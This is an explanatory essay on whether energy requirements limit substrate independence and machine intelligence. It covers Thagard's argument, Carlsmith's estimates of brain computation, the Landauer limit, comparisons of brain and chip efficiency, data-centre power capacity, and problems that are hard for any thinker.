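The philosopher Paul Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues as follows.

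1. All information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy use depends on the material that does the processing.
3. So information processing depends on its material.

Conclusion: substrate independence is false.

He uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He admits that the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because A can depend on B and B on C without A depending on C, so he supports it with examples. He thinks cooking gave early humans enough energy from their food to support larger brains. He also points out that a neural network built out of toilet paper would be too slow, fragile and energy-intensive to be useful.

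Both premises are true. Turing's proof that all universal machines can compute the same things leaves out energy, so it can't show that every material would make a usable brain. But strict substrate independence covers only materials that can carry the brain's organisation, and toilet paper can't carry one that depends on fast timing. To refute the thesis, Thagard would need a material that carried the brain's whole organisation and still produced a different mind because it got its energy from another source, and he doesn't have one. His examples do suggest that far fewer materials would work than philosophers have imagined, which is close to Chirimuuta's view that brains are practically medium dependent.

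The capability claim is safer still, since Thagard says that his argument does not make artificial intelligence impossible and allows that engineers might achieve it by methods that ignore how human minds work. He objects to the idea of replacing neurons one at a time by pointing out that surgeons have implanted artificial hearts since 1982 but still use them only as temporary replacements, partly because they are hard to power. But a heart-lung machine, which pumps a patient's blood during surgery, stands beside the operating table and runs on mains electricity. A machine that does intellectual work doesn't have to fit inside a skull either, so the question is whether anyone can supply as much energy as it needs.

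### How much computing it takes to match a brain

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared four ways of estimating the computing needed. He measured computing in floating-point operations, each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

He puts most weight on a method that starts from the brain's own signals.

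1. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ impulses reach synapses each second.
3. A model needs perhaps 1 to 100 operations to work out what each arriving impulse does.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning too, though he is much less sure of that. He expects the brain's other chemical signals to add little, because most are slow or rare. For example, a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptides.

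Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The whole brain exceeds the retina by a factor of a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up his estimate therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But artificial networks that predict the retina's output in more detail need far more computing, and scaling up from them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also used the physical limits on computing to set a maximum, and he briefly considered how much information moves around the brain.

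He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 per cent. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low figures. An older calculation also falls near the middle of his range. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, estimated that sending a nerve impulse takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre. If the brain spends 10 watts on signals that each travel about a millimetre between synapses, it can send 2 × 10¹⁵ of them a second.

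These figures can be used to compare a brain with a chip. Nvidia's Rubin graphics processor, released in 2026, can do about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ eight-bit operations a second and draws roughly two kilowatts, which works out to about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule.

| Computing needed to match a brain | Operations per joule for a 20-watt brain | Power Rubin would use for the same arithmetic | More efficient |
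|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ a second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 watts | the chip, about 18 times |
| 10¹⁵ a second | 5 × 10¹³ | 114 watts | the brain, about 6 times |
| 10¹⁷ a second | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 11,400 watts | the brain, about 570 times |

The chip and the brain would be equally efficient if the brain performed 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That figure is well inside Carlsmith's range, so nobody can yet say which is more efficient on this measure. Counting sixteen-bit operations instead would cut the chip's measured efficiency to about a quarter. The brain's would fall to about a fifth if the rest of the body were counted, since a brain can't work without a body, which uses about 100 watts at rest.

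The table also leaves out memory. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs one byte, a copy of a brain would fill the fast memory of about 350 Rubin chips, which together draw 700 kilowatts. On the middle estimate, those chips could run thousands of copies of the same brain at once, so running only one would waste nearly all of their computing power. Thagard cites a much higher estimate, in which simulating a network the size of the human brain on ordinary computers would take half a gigawatt, about as much as a nuclear power station produces.

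Comparing the energy used to complete a task avoids some of these uncertainties. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, including cooling. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and few people could write a useful answer so quickly. A model can use far more energy when it reasons at length about a hard problem, and training takes even more. Google researchers estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used 1,287 megawatt-hours, as much as about 370 brains use in their first 20 years. But a model is trained once for all its copies, while every person has to learn separately.

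### The Landauer limit

Physics sets the minimum energy that some steps of a computation must use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit must release heat.

1. The molecule is in the left half of the box if the bit is 0 and in the right half if it is 1.
2. To erase the bit, someone who doesn't know its value has to make sure that the molecule ends up on the left. They can remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only half the space.
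3. The molecule presses on the piston with pressure $kT/V$, where $V$ is the volume it has left. Halving the volume therefore takes work:

$$W = \int_{V_0/2}^{V_0} \frac{kT}{V}\,dV = kT\ln 2$$

4. The molecule is no hotter at the end, so all this work has passed into the surroundings as heat.

Here $V_0$ is the volume of the whole box, $T$ is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. No other device can erase a bit with less heat. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of $k \ln 2$, and erasing it reduces that to zero. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. In 2012 physicists in Lyon stored a bit in the position of a tiny glass bead held by a laser, and found that the heat approached this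 limit when they erased the bit slowly.

At body temperature (310 kelvins), erasing one bit takes at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts is enough for at most about 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, a brain can't do more operations per second than that. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain has enough energy for nearly seven million erasures per operation.

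This maximum is a very loose estimate of what the brain actually does. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded for Carlsmith's research, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared it to using the world's population as an upper limit on fraudulent votes in an American election. He still thought it a useful answer to people who say that matching a brain would take an extremely detailed simulation. But it doesn't strictly limit how much computing a simulation could need. Predicting the path of every splinter when a glass shatters, for example, could take an enormous amount of computing, even though the glass isn't calculating anything. Carlsmith also says that the method isn't airtight.

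A computer could avoid much of this energy use by not erasing anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a machine can keep all its intermediate results, copy the answer, and then run backwards to return its memory to the starting state. Engineers call this reversible computing, but nobody has yet built a large, useful machine that works this way. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), physicists who study how much energy computing uses mostly regard it as a non-starter.

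Cooling the computer doesn't help on Earth. At a lower temperature $T_c$, each erasure releases only $kT_c \ln 2$, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat out into surroundings at temperature $T_h$. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total energy used is at least

$$kT_c \ln 2 \times \frac{T_h}{T_c} = kT_h \ln 2$$

which is what the erasure would have cost without the refrigerator.

### Whether the brain is already close to the limit

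Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, thinks the brain's energy efficiency is within a factor of about ten of the best possible for a conventional computer of its size. If he is right, engineers can't make machines vastly more efficient than brains without a new kind of computing.

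- **Reliability.** The chance that heat accidentally flips a bit is roughly $e^{-E/kT}$, where $E$ is the energy used to hold it in place. If $E$ is only $kT \ln 2$, that chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. With fifty times as much energy it is about one in 10¹⁵.
- **Precision.** A synapse multiplies signals by letting charged atoms through, and their number varies randomly. A result accurate to eight bits takes about 65,000 of them, which costs about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
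- **Wiring.** The brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibres, and by Cannell's estimate, sending ten bits a second along all of them takes about 1 watt.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three claims. A computer can use a lot of energy to hold a bit securely, then recover most of it when the bit is erased. It can also multiply digitally, and erasing the sixteen bits of two eight-bit numbers takes about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, some 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

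Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which, like brains, throw away the energy that holds each bit. He accepted that he should have said so more consistently. He still thinks the low figure for digital multiplication is unrealistic, because it leaves out the circuits that do the work and the wires between them.

With that qualification, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The reply is right that thermodynamics leaves a lot of room for improvement. Cannell may be right that engineers will find those improvements very hard to achieve, but that is a forecast about inventions, which is a weaker reason to rule something out than a law of physics.

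Physicists also disagree about how efficient evolution has made the brain. David Wolpert presumes that an organ that uses so much energy is highly optimised. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and notes that cells sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). Both could be right, because evolution may have made the brain nearly as efficient as its cells allow, while the cells themselves are far from the limit.

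Cannell's calculation also depends on the assumption that the brain needs most of the operations it performs. A system can use little energy per operation and still waste energy on unnecessary operations. Engineers can often remove many of the connections in a trained artificial network with little loss of performance, and the same might be true of a brain. In an extreme case, when someone takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head, their brain uses about 1,200 joules, while a chip needs roughly 10⁻¹¹ joules. There was no selection pressure for people to do this kind of arithmetic efficiently.

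### Efficiency and capacity

Efficiency is how much work a system does per joule, and capacity is how much it can do altogether. A less efficient system can have far more capacity if it gets enough power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Anthropic and Amazon use, as the largest. Its capacity is about 1,037 megawatts, enough to power 52 million human brains. Colossus 2, the largest in September, has about 946 megawatts, enough for 47 million. Epoch says such estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They cover only the computing equipment, and cooling can add 20 to 40 per cent.

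Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Epoch's figures imply that it matches about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, for a total of 2.4 × 10²¹. This would match 240 million brains on Carlsmith's low estimate and 24,000 on his high estimate. On his middle estimate, Colossus 2 does the arithmetic of 2.4 million brains, even though it is about 20 times less energy-efficient than a brain. It can't necessarily do the work of 2.4 million people, because nobody has software that turns arithmetic into thought as effectively as a brain does.

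Material alone doesn't determine how much energy a computation takes, because silicon chips can also differ a great deal in efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists a Huawei site at Horinger in China that draws 170 megawatts and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 800 at Colossus 2, which also uses silicon chips.

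One argument that energy matters is that computing capacity has to be paid for. Horinger cost about 6.4 billion dollars, or 79,000 dollars for each H100's worth of computing. If the equipment lasts five years and electricity costs seven cents per kilowatt-hour, computing equal to one brain would cost about 8,000 dollars a year for equipment and 640 for electricity on the middle estimate, far less than a skilled worker's salary. On the high estimate, it would cost about 850,000 dollars a year, more than almost anyone earns. Whether machines could be cheaper than people at today's prices therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right, and on how much less computing a machine might need if it works differently from a brain.

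A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, as in the calculation by Yudkowsky and Soares, would use 10,000 times as much power as an equally efficient machine running at human speed, because each thought would take the same amount of energy. That would be 200 kilowatts for a machine as efficient as a brain and, on the middle estimate, more than a megawatt for one running on Rubin chips.

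Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Removing 1,037 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 25 tonnes of water a second. Cooling gets harder when engineers pack chips closely together, because a block of chips twice as long, wide and high produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface to lose it from. Engineers therefore have to spread large machines out or pipe coolant deep inside them, and spreading them out makes signals travel further. Light in a fibre takes about 2.5 microseconds to cross a hall 500 metres long, and a chip running at a billion ticks a second completes 2,500 ticks in that time.

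AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that comparisons should count communication as well as arithmetic, because moving information between components takes time, space and wiring. TEPS stands for "traversed edges per second", the rate at which a computer can follow links in a large network. AI Impacts counts each impulse that reaches a synapse as one link followed, which puts the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In late 2025 a cluster of about 8,000 H100 chips set a record of roughly 4.1 × 10¹⁴, within the brain's estimated range. But the chips alone draw nearly six megawatts, as much as almost 300,000 brains. The brain is therefore far more efficient on this measure, which makes Thagard's objection much stronger here than in the comparison of arithmetic. However, the record was for following links at random through a huge network, a kind of work that designers of AI systems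 try to avoid by keeping related data close together.

Power supply may become a limit sooner than heat or delay. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), companies have announced more than 350 data-centre campuses of over 100 megawatts each since 2021, and the largest would generate their own electricity off the public grid. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000. Unless chips became more efficient, one site would then need more electricity than the whole world generates today. The growth will therefore have to slow or rely on more efficient chips, but machines would be left with less computing capacity than a single brain only if it stopped very early.

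### Theories of intelligence based on physics

Some physical limits apply to every kind of computer. According to quantum mechanics, a system with energy $E$ can go through at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ distinguishable states a second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. This limit depends only on energy, not on what the system is made of. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used it to calculate that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A computer that reached this limit would have to convert its whole mass into energy, so it would resemble a nuclear explosion.

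In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) tries to derive limits on intelligence by extending Landauer's argument from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. In this theory, an irreversible step requires at least an amount equal to a "force" multiplied by a characteristic scale, both of which depend on the physical system that stores the information. For heat, the force is temperature and the scale is Boltzmann's constant, which gives Landauer's limit. Fagan calls the theory "substrate-neutral" because the bound has the same form in nerve cells, silicon and spinning particles, even though its value differs between them.

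He then defines intelligence as

$$\chi = \frac{W}{I}$$

- $\chi$, the Greek letter chi, is the system's intelligence.
- $W$ is the physical work towards a goal that the system brings about, including work that it only sets off, as when someone presses a button that starts a crane.
- $I$ is the amount of information that the system irreversibly processes on the way.

$\chi$ measures efficiency, so a limit on it doesn't limit how much a large system can do. A thousand identical machines working side by side would do a thousand times the work and process a thousand times the information, so $\chi$ would be the same as for one machine. The measure is also a poor fit for some intellectual work, because a proof of a difficult theorem may lead to very little physical work.

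Fagan's theory, which extends to quantum measurement and black holes, appears in a single-author preprint, and he presents its account of gravity as a hypothesis. The theory deserves much less confidence than Landauer's limit, which experiments support. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter physical requirements, including a constant flow of energy that a paused program lacks, but these are requirements for being alive, not for performing well.

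### Limits that apply to every thinker

A machine free of the limits of biology would still have limits, because some problems are hard for any thinker, whatever it is made of and however much power it has.

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast is useful until the error has grown a thousandfold. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would add only another 20 days. In the real atmosphere, better measurements help even less, because errors in the smallest eddies grow within minutes. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks, however good the measurements are.

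People without instruments or computers can rarely forecast more than a day or two ahead, which is far short of that limit. Machines have already come much closer to it. Chaos is less of an obstacle to control than to prediction. In 1990 physicists at the University of Maryland showed that small, well-timed nudges can keep some chaotic systems in a regular pattern, much as a cyclist stays upright by constantly correcting the steering.

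Other problems take too many steps. Mathematicians have proved that, for chess on larger and larger boards, the time needed to find perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Trying every key to break a code also takes exponentially more steps as the key gets longer. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If a computer erased just one bit for each value it tried, at Landauer's limit, trying them all would take as much energy as about three trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. A quantum computer could in principle search in about 10³⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach. But a clever thinker might find a weakness in the code or persuade someone to hand over the key. Problems that are hard in general can also be easy in many of the cases people care about. Sixty cities can be visited in about 10⁸² orders, yet programs routinely find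 the shortest route through far more cities without checking every order.

Thinking also can't replace missing evidence, which is one reason Kelly doubts that greater intelligence would bring unlimited progress. To tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, an observer needs around 10,000 tosses, because with fewer, chance can hide the difference. With only 100 tosses, a more intelligent observer would do no better than anyone else, though it might think to weigh the coin or measure its shape. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but their theory didn't fix its mass, and they needed a collider 27 kilometres around to find it in 2012.

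Good analysis can sometimes make new experiments unnecessary. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that might each have taken a laboratory months or years to work out. It learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had already measured. But some experiments would still take years. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years requires a ten-year trial, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts who will develop it.
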